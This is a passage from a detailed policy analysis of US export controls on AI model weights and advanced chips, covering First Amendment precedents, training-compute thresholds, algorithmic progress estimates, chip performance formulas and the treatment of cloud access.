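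The precedents come from the 1990s, when the government controlled encryption software as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and challenged the requirement that he get a licence before publishing it. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the panel reasoned that people write source code partly for other people to read and analyse. It also rejected the government's argument that code loses protection because it can make a computer do something. The reasoning in *Bernstein* is influential but not binding, because the court withdrew the opinion after agreeing to rehear the case, and the litigation ended without a new decision on the question.

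*Junger v. Daley*, decided by the Sixth Circuit in 2000, is binding precedent in that circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it also said that because code is functional, the government can regulate it under a less demanding standard than the one for restrictions on ideas. The government had by then loosened its encryption rules, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the old ones were valid.

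Neither case is about model weights, which nobody writes and nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. Another Lawfare article concludes that a limit on transferring weights regulates the dangerous capabilities they enable, not what they express, which is generally nothing. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits for source code, which is far more expressive. An opposing Lawfare article argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to count as pure speech, which the government may restrict only for a compelling reason and by narrow means. The article acknowledges that this point is contestable. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) takes up the same question, which no appeals court had settled when BIS wrote the rule.

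The comparison with source code seems to favour the government. The strongest passages in *Bernstein* rely on humans reading the code, so they would not obviously help someone defending compiled code, let alone weights. Researchers do study weights to learn how models work, but they use software to do it and usually find it very difficult. The wording of the control list slightly helps the other side. In its entry for encryption software, BIS states that it controls the software for its "functional capacity" and not for any informational value. It made no such statement about model weights, which it had grouped with technical information instead of software.

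The free-speech question was less pressing for 4E091 itself, because developers could publish weights without a licence. A defendant charged with a secret transfer could hardly argue that the rule had stopped publication. The government could not defend a rule that covered open weights in this way, and some American officials may have wanted such a rule by the summer of 2026. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that both the American and Chinese governments had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models.

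Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that lawmakers should build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime for model weights without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. The standard protections are those in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required the censor to act quickly, bear the burden of justifying a refusal, and accept prompt review by a judge. 4E091 would have done poorly against these requirements. BIS presumed that it would deny applications for most destinations, so the applicant had to justify approval, and ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the statute under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies.

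In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) focuses more on what a control can achieve. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so he argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. He opens with a case involving closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The directive identified the models by name, so applying it did not require counting operations or estimating R.

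Khawam's premise about publication also implies limits on what governments can do about models already released. Uren thought the Trump administration was certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that cannot receive specified American items without a licence. A listing can cut a developer off from American suppliers, but it cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. A Chinese ban on future releases would not have lowered R under Note 2 either, because the test was based on the most advanced model that anyone "has" published.

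## How well training compute stands in for capability

In the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Its case for a threshold at 10^26 operations had four premises:

- With a fixed architecture, more training compute goes with better performance.
- Models trained with 10^26 operations would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security.
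- Models trained with less had already spread around the world, so controlling them would achieve nothing.
- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips.

BIS also said it would consider better measures of capability if they appeared. The main difficulty is that using compute to measure capability assumes a "fixed architecture", but developers kept changing their methods while the threshold stayed the same.

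### More compute, better scores

The evidence for a link between compute and performance is good. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Their method gives each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability, so that the gap between the two predicts the score. GPT-4, from March 2023, comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For models trained with the same recipe, they assume this relationship:

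C = k × ln F + b

In the equation C = k ln(F) + b, C is capability, F is the number of training operations, k sets how much extra compute helps, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, had enough data to estimate k, which averaged 0.168. At that slope, ten times the compute raises C by 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39. That is more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which supports BIS's claim, although the sample is small.

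Doubling training compute adds about 0.12 to measured capability at any scale, so 10^26 operations is not a special point in this relationship. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year, so a model trained with 1.4 × 10^26 operations would be about two and a half months of ordinary progress ahead of an otherwise identical one trained with 7 × 10^25.

The models an exporter has to classify also come from different developers and years, so b varies as well as F. According to *AI software progress*, a page by Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later training of a smaller model. GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the same scale. With unchanged methods and the average slope, closing that gap would have taken about 28 times as much compute. GPT-5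 also scores higher than Grok 4, which scores 2.51 and had the largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, which appears in the formula as a rise in b. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so the compute requirement fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. At that rate, a model trained with 10^25 operations matches one trained with 10^26 about sixteen months earlier. The uncertainty is large because k is in the exponent. Across the three Llama families, the plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50.

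Other estimates are both higher and lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three that come to roughly 3 or 4 times a year. In the same month, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. That guess includes post-training (the stages after pre-training), which most published estimates capture poorly. It comes from an informal newsletter by Anson Ho, who also led the benchmark study, so the two estimates are not independent.

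The highest estimate of algorithmic progress, about 60× per year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, including levels that other models had reached long before. Catching up may well be easier than leading, but the rate of catch-up is arguably the more relevant measure for export controls, which are meant to keep others from obtaining what the leaders already have.

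The table applies these rates to the 22 months that 4E091 was in the regulations. The last column shows how many operations it would have taken in November 2026 to match a model that needed 10^26 in January 2025.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute | Operations needed by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, low end | 3 times | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 3.6 × 10^24 |
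| Epoch AI | 10 times | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| MIRI | 60 times | 5 × 10^22 |

The last row is hard to believe. It implies that a training run smaller than the one used for the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's examples could match the capability of a very large model of early 2025. Such a rate may hold for a while at one level of capability, but it probably cannot continue for two years. Even the slowest rate in the table leaves the threshold almost eight times too high to cover the capability it was set for.

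Some research is more favourable to compute thresholds. An earlier study estimated a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small model one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that took more compute. In their reconstruction, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data produced 88 per cent of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale.

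If efficiency gains depend on scale, developers with little compute benefit less from them, and a high operation count remains a barrier. But the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. It also suspects that much of the progress came from better training data, which the experiments did not test.

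An operation count also treats every operation as equally useful. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute, and BIS's note on synthetic data would have counted only part of the teacher's contribution. Reinforcement learning can improve a model far more per operation than further pre-training. It produced the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, and Epoch AI found that on some benchmarks these were as big an improvement as the transformer. The count excludes the computation a model uses while answering, although the same weights can perform better when run for longer. For this reason, Epoch AI does not try to infer the training compute of reasoning models from their scores.

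### Models above and below 10^26

Grok-3 was the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 training operations in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI released it in February 2025, a month after the AI Diffusion Rule took effect. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, but gave estimates above 10^26 for only two: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26.

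Forecasters expected the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to grow quickly. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable ones by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a range of 45 to 148 released models by the end of 2028. Sexton's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (May 2026) still referred to "only a handful", but it relied on Epoch AI's figures from 2025.

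The actual number at the end of 2026 is uncertain because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their biggest models (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). Outsiders can try to estimate training compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 10^26 might therefore have used 4.5 × 10^25.

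On 4 December 2026, fifteen days after the repeal of 4E091, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that some were well below the figure. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, reports that he later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

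His total may still differ from BIS's, which could have included the training compute of a larger closed Claude model that wrote some of the training data. But by the usual count, which leaves out that compute, the control did not cover some of the most capable models in the world.

This does not fully refute BIS's prediction about danger, for which it cited the judgement of technical experts across the government. McCandlish said only "most", and a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations. If so, 4E091 would have covered the two models that the Commerce Department singled out by name in June 2026. But even a close observer's estimates can be far off. The same commenter had earlier put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 operations and now thinks that several of those models were below 10^26.

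Evidence of actual harm is scarcer. Polls in June and September 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. But the model's weights were not public, so the polls are weak evidence of what would happen if someone stole the weights and removed the safeguards.

### What had spread, and what still needed advanced chips

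BIS was right that models below the threshold of 10^26 operations were widely available, at least up to about 3.6 × 10^25. That is the estimate for the Chinese GLM-4-Plus, the largest foreign model with a numerical estimate in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B had used about as many operations. The claim that foreign suppliers had comparable models was weaker between that level and the threshold, where all the models with estimates were American and most were closed.

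The premise also became outdated. It described the models of January 2025, but the exclusion applied equally to a closed model trained in 2026 with 8 × 10^25 operations and much better methods, whose weights had not spread. The loss from leaving such a model uncontrolled may be limited, since others soon catch up. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities scored as high as the best closed model had six or seven months earlier.

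The premise about chips has held up best. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, assuming the peak speed in the Commission's examples and 40 per cent utilisation. With chips a tenth as fast, it would need 290,000. That is possible in principle, but the cost and the electricity required would rule it out for almost everyone.

Advanced chips are no longer scarce for the companies that can buy them, though. According to Lee (2025), the largest data center in 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so that single site could do more than four runs of 10^26 operations a month. BIS cared about 10^26 because of the capability it expected at that level. If the compute needed for that capability fell sixfold a year, about 1,100 H100s could have reached it in 100 days by November 2026.

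### The policy debate

The main positions date from 2024, before BIS wrote the rule. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler argued that compute was the best first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can verify it. They also called it an imperfect proxy and said that crossing a threshold should lead to notification and closer study, such as tests of what the model can do, but should not by itself determine the restrictions.

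Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds, as governments were using them, were shortsighted and likely to fail. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that regulators were overestimating anyone's ability to predict which abilities would emerge at which scale.

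Events have supported Hooker's argument that the relationship between compute and capability is changing. The case for using compute as a first filter has held up better than the case for a threshold of 10^26, since Heim and Koessler expected regulators to update the number and add other measures. BIS relied more heavily on compute than they had recommended. Under 4E091, crossing the threshold led directly to a licence requirement and, for most destinations, a presumption of denial.

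Epoch AI later warned that a fixed threshold would cover so many models that regulators would have to either handle them all or keep raising it. Anthropic wants a lower threshold. It called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to IT之家. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently, which makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-serving.

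Others would supplement or replace the compute count. The European Commission can already designate a model below its compute threshold as risky because of the model's capabilities. California and New York have no such explicit power, but Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's yearly review can recommend changes to the definitions. Sexton argues for a federal definition based on capability.

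In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Using loss would fix the main weakness of an operation count, because loss improves when methods improve. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning, including much of their skill at science and programming. A limit based on loss alone could therefore miss a model that became dangerous late in training.

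### Two kinds of error

A compute threshold can restrict harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and moving it reduces one error but increases the other. By Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have raised the number of models above it from about two to 33, before any exclusion for published weights. The added models would have included GPT-4 and Inflection-2, both from 2023 and long since overtaken. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would have left every model with a known estimate uncontrolled, including any dangerous ones. Only a measure that tracks capability more closely can reduce both errors at once.

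A licensing system can tolerate considerable overreach because the threshold is only its first step. If a weather model's training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, its developer applies for a licence, and officials can look at the model itself. BIS said that it would consider the model's performance, the destination and the recipient's security when reviewing applications. A harmless model caught by the threshold would then mean a delay of some months and some legal fees. If one leak could do as much damage as BIS feared, stopping one bad transfer would justify many needless applications. The presumption of denial weakened this safeguard, since BIS might have refused a licence for a harmless model anyway.

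A criminal charge has no such second step, so the prosecution would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. Someone who wilfully exported the weather model without a licence could be convicted, and possibly imprisoned, even if every expert agreed that it was useless to a weapons programme. A prosecutor might drop the case or a judge might pass a lighter sentence because the model was harmless, but that would not be a defence.

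Knowingly evading the licensing system justifies some penalty even if the exported model is harmless, because officials cannot check which models are harmless if exporters don't apply. The law can likewise punish a good driver for driving without a licence. This argument is less convincing as a reason for a severe penalty when the compute threshold is a poor guide to danger, and it depends on the exporter having been able to tell that the model was over the threshold.

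If the compute threshold misses a dangerous model, regulators can amend the list or order a company to seek a licence for that model. Courts cannot apply those changes to earlier exports. If a model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and no other control applied, exporting its weights would not have been a crime under 4E091, however dangerous the model proved.

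## How chips are classified by performance

BIS classifies AI chips by numerical measures, as it does model weights. Several prosecutors have brought cases over AI chips, but none is known to have brought one under 4E091, the entry for model weights. The entry for advanced chips, 3A090, uses two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's computing speed, adjusted for the bit length of the numbers it processes. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of silicon that delivers it. Both measures describe the chip itself, unlike training compute, which describes how a model was made.

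### The formulas and the thresholds

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. The technical notes to 3A090 call this a multiply-accumulate computation and use "MacTOPS" for the number of trillions of them that the chip could perform each second at its theoretical peak. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The formula includes the 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure in teraflops or TOPS on the data sheet. The bit length is the length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips usually run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by bit length gives much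 the same TPP at each length. If the results differ, the chip's TPP is the highest of them.

The second formula is:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area is measured in square millimetres. It excludes memory dies and includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the raised kind found in all leading chips.

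| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

If BIS had used TPP alone, a buyer could have got round the control by ordering a larger number of smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of 1,800 on a 300 mm² die has a performance density of 6 and falls under 3A090.a. On a 500 mm² die, its density is 3.6 and it falls under 3A090.b. On a 600 mm² die, its density is 3 and it falls under neither. A maker can therefore take the chip out of the entry without reducing its speed, but doubling the die area from 300 to 600 mm² makes it expensive.

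The difference between paragraphs 3A090.a and 3A090.b matters mainly for licence exceptions. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which introduced this version of the test, also created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. It let exporters send 3A090.b chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting for its answer, without a full licence application. Data-centre chips under 3A090.a did not qualify.

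### Two chips from their data sheets

Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 teraflops at 8 bits for the version of the H100 built for large servers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a feature that doubles the speed when half the weights are zeros in a fixed pattern. The technical notes count only dense calculations, which don't use this feature, so the relevant figure is half as large, 1,979 teraflops. The die measures 814 mm².

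TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

Either result would be enough to put the H100 in 3A090.a, with more than three times the required value.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, can perform 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second. It uses the same large die as the H100, with much of the circuitry switched off.

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

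The H20 misses 3A090.b.1 by 32 points of TPP, so a version about 1.4 per cent faster would have been covered. It misses 3A090.b.2 because its performance density is under 3.2. The notes count the area of the whole die whether or not the chip uses it, so the H20's idle circuitry lowers its density. At the same speed, a die smaller than 740 mm² would have brought the chip under 3A090.b.2.

### From the chip to the server

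Few buyers import bare chips. Entry 4A090 therefore covers computers, circuit boards and other components that contain a chip meeting the limits of 3A090. The test applies to each chip separately. A server with a single H100 falls under 4A090, while a server with eight H20s does not, although their combined TPP of 18,944 is higher than the H100's. (The data-centre control of November 2026, with its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, does add chips together.)

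Some servers fall under a different entry on the control list because of another function, usually encryption. The 2022 rule covered them with a catch-all phrase for any other listed item that met the chip parameters. In 2023 BIS replaced the phrase with new .z paragraphs in nine existing entries. A server that contains an H100 and falls under the encryption entry, 5A002, is now classified as 5A002.z. The change made little difference to what was controlled, but exporters can now tell from the classification code that the chip rules apply.

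### "Designed or marketed for data centers"

Classification also depends on what a chip is designed and marketed for. A note to 3A090 excludes a chip with a TPP under 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Between 1,600 and 4,800, two chips with the same speed and die area can therefore be classified differently because one is for gaming computers and the other is for servers.

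The entry covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its purpose, though purpose can still affect which exceptions are available. It therefore covers Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022 with a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia then made a slower version for Chinese gamers, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,708. This version falls outside the entry because of the note as well as its lower speed. If Nvidia had marketed it for data centres, it would probably have been controlled, because its die is small enough to give it a performance density above 5.92.

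Courts are used to ruling on intention and advertising, which are in some ways easier to establish than an operation count because brochures and emails are ordinary evidence. But the note doesn't specify whose marketing matters. A dealer who sells server racks full of gaming cards to a cloud company is marketing the cards for data centres in the ordinary sense, possibly against the maker's wishes.

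The criterion is hardest to apply for a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, because it may not know how fast the finished product will run or who will buy it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) therefore requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are 3A090.a items designed or marketed for data centres unless they can show otherwise. One way to do so is to deal with a designer that BIS has approved or authorised, and another is for a trusted factory or packager to confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Transistor count is a crude substitute for TPP, but a factory can check it without relying on the customer. Morrison Foerster explain that the November 2026 rule narrowed these routes for other designers, depending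 on where they or their parent companies are headquartered.

### Designing to the line

In August 2022 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China. In October BIS published the original general test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It controlled a chip if its speed multiplied by bit length reached 4,800 and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition was aimed at training, in which thousands of chips work on one model and constantly pass results to each other.

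Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in China with the same total processing performance (TPP) as the A100 and H100, changing only the links between chips, which ran at 400 gigabytes a second.

| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Inside the 2022 test | Inside the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | No | Yes |
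| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |

Slower links between chips make training less efficient, but engineers can compensate by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. So the interconnect condition was a poor way to prevent such training.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the interconnect bandwidth threshold and added one for performance density, which brought Nvidia's A800 and H800 under control. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the changes as closing loopholes. The changes were due to take effect on 17 November, but within a week of announcing them the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied to its data-centre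 chips immediately.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which has 15 per cent of the H100's processing speed. Because the rules no longer included an interconnect condition, Nvidia restored the interconnect speed to the full 900 gigabytes a second. It also gave the chip faster memory than the H100's, because TPP does not measure memory speed.

Memory speed matters a great deal for running a model, as opposed to training it. To write one token for one user, a chip has to read all of the model's active weights from memory. If those take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, which limits each chip to that many tokens per second. With many users at once, each reading of the weights serves all of them, so calculation speed becomes the bottleneck and the H100 is faster. But for some of the work that AI companies most want done, the H20, which fell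 outside the entry, was competitive with the H100, which was at three times the threshold.

This time the government extended the controls without amending the entry. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for export to China, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia told investors that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments it could no longer use. By August the government had begun to grant licences.

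The EAR allow BIS to impose a licence requirement on a particular company by notifying it. The H20 stayed outside 3A090, so someone who applied the published formulas in May 2025 would have classified it correctly without learning that Nvidia needed a licence. Nvidia made the requirement public because it had to tell its shareholders. A letter is quick and makes the requirement clear to its recipient, but it lacks the main advantage of a published number, which is that everyone can apply it.

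### The January 2026 review policy

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, as Pillsbury report. The implementing rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips going to users in China or Macau if they have:

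- a TPP under 21,000, and
- a total DRAM bandwidth, meaning the speed of all connections between the chip and its main memory, under 6,500 gigabytes a second.

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800. The MI325X has a bandwidth of 6,000 and a TPP of about 20,919, less than half a per cent below the TPP limit. BIS evidently chose the products first and then set the limits to include them. Nvidia's B200, from the following generation, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000.

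Chips keep their classification under these limits. An H200 is still a 3A090.a item, and shipping one to China without a licence still violates the EAR. The rule changed only the prospect of getting a licence, and only for applicants who accept its conditions. The chips must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Total exports of a product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what is shipped to American customers, so a million H200s delivered in the United States would allow exports of half a million. The exporter must show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, describe the buyer's physical security and list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

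An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must also test a sample from every shipment, and the testing must take place in the United States. The policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent to China from anywhere else. Because Taiwan's TSMC makes the H200, the chips must first pass through the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff.

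One condition concerns model weights. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that neither it nor its customers will transfer weights trained on the chips to any user not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS authorises it. The condition sets no minimum amount of training compute, such as 10^26 operations. The government was therefore restricting some weights more broadly through chip licences, based on which chips trained the model, while it was declining to enforce 4E091.

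The policy still appears to be in force in early December 2026, though trade under it has stalled. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the first chips were arriving, but that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 units, had to stay outside the mainland. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

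The most likely explanation is China's import restrictions. AsiaOne reported that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing was restricting imports to reduce dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, also treats the US approval as still in effect. The rule that repealed 4E091 two days later also changed other chip controls, but BIS listed no change to the January policy in its summary.

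### How the chip and weight measures compare

A laboratory can test a chip by running it, measuring its memory and link speeds, and opening the package to measure the die. No comparable test exists for a file of weights. The January 2026 policy depends on chip testing, since a laboratory must certify that TPP and the other specifications are no higher than the applicant stated. Testing has limits, because TPP is a theoretical peak that no real program reaches, and the notes let an exporter use the highest speed the maker claims in a manual or brochure. But a chip that measures 1,500 teraflops at 8 bits cannot be an H20, even if it is labeled as one.

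A chip's TPP is also much more widely known than the number of operations used to train a model, which perhaps only the developer knows. The chip's maker publishes its speed, technical reviewers publish its die area, and a buyer, freight forwarder or customs officer who has the model number can look up the classification. Foundries are an exception, and people outside Nvidia had no way to look up the H20 letter before the company disclosed it. The law around the number is also complicated. One company or trade group told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but said it had rewritten 3A090 partly to make the calculations easier.

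Whether people can look up an item's classification matters for criminal liability, because a prosecutor has to show what the defendant knew. Someone who sells H100s can see from a public data sheet that they are at three times the threshold. Someone who passes on a copy of a model's weights might have no similar document showing how much compute was used to train it. The difference is smaller for chips near the threshold, and smaller still for chips whose classification depends on how they are marketed.

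Makers can lawfully design below either threshold. Nvidia did so three times in under a year and a half, counting the gaming card, each time giving up something that TPP or the interconnect test measured and keeping what the test left out. Avoidance is easier for a model developer, which needs no new product. It can stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and recover the lost performance through better data or methods, which don't count towards the threshold. If McCandlish is right, most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 operations, with no sign that the company was trying to avoid a control that nobody enforced. The most capable models may still have needed more compute, which would have discouraged deliberate avoidance, since few laboratories would hold back their best product to avoid a licence application.

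Both thresholds become outdated as chips get faster, and a fixed TPP threshold covers more and more ordinary products. The thresholds of 4,800 for TPP and 5.92 for performance density are just below the values for the A100, a chip from 2020, at 4,992 and about 6.0. Within two and a half years of the A100's release, a gaming card had passed the TPP threshold, and by 2026 the upper limit for case-by-case review was more than four times the original 4,800. Thresholds in the export controls on computers have also risen. BIS adopted a measure called adjusted peak performance in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), with a threshold of 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second for the main computer entry. By the early 2020s that threshold had risen to 70 trillion. When BIS opened the way for the H200, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler likewise said that controls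 "should evolve with changes in technology".

Better training methods also affect the thresholds for both chips and weights. They do not change a chip's TPP, but they let a given number of chips train a more capable model, so the same shipment of H20s becomes more useful to its buyer each year. The effect on weights is more direct because the methods reduce the number of operations needed to train the controlled model itself.

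Developers are shifting to shorter numbers, which chips process faster. An H100 running at its peak for an hour performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations at 16 bits and twice as many at 8 bits. Its TPP is the same in both cases because TPP adjusts for bit length. Entry 4E091 did not, so a developer who switched to 8-bit training would have reached 10^26 operations in half the chip-hours. The resulting model would not necessarily have been better than one trained for the same time at 16 bits.

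## Which transfers and cloud services the rules reached

The 4E091 control applied only when someone moved a model's weights. A laboratory in California could have trained a closed model with 10^27 operations and sold access to it abroad without asking BIS for permission. BIS wrote in the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule that it was focusing on the physical location of weights and large clusters of chips, and was placing no new restrictions on user applications or APIs.

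An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send a prompt to the developer's computers and receive the model's answer, while the weights stay on those computers. BIS had long treated hosted software similarly. According to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), several BIS advisory opinions took the position that running software on an American server for users abroad is not an export, provided the users cannot download the software and do not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

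BIS also drew the distinction for safety reasons. Developers usually build in safeguards that stop a chatbot or API from helping with tasks such as weapons development, and someone who has the weights can remove these safeguards more easily. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive had a wider effect than 4E091 would have, because Anthropic responded by switching off two hosted models for every customer.

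### The licence requirement and its one exception

Any export, reexport or in-country transfer of 4E091 weights needed a licence, even to Canada or the United Kingdom. BIS exempted deemed exports to staff, so a laboratory based in the United States or another favoured country could let its permanent regular employees work with the weights, whatever their citizenship. The exemption did not cover a visiting researcher employed by an Indian university.

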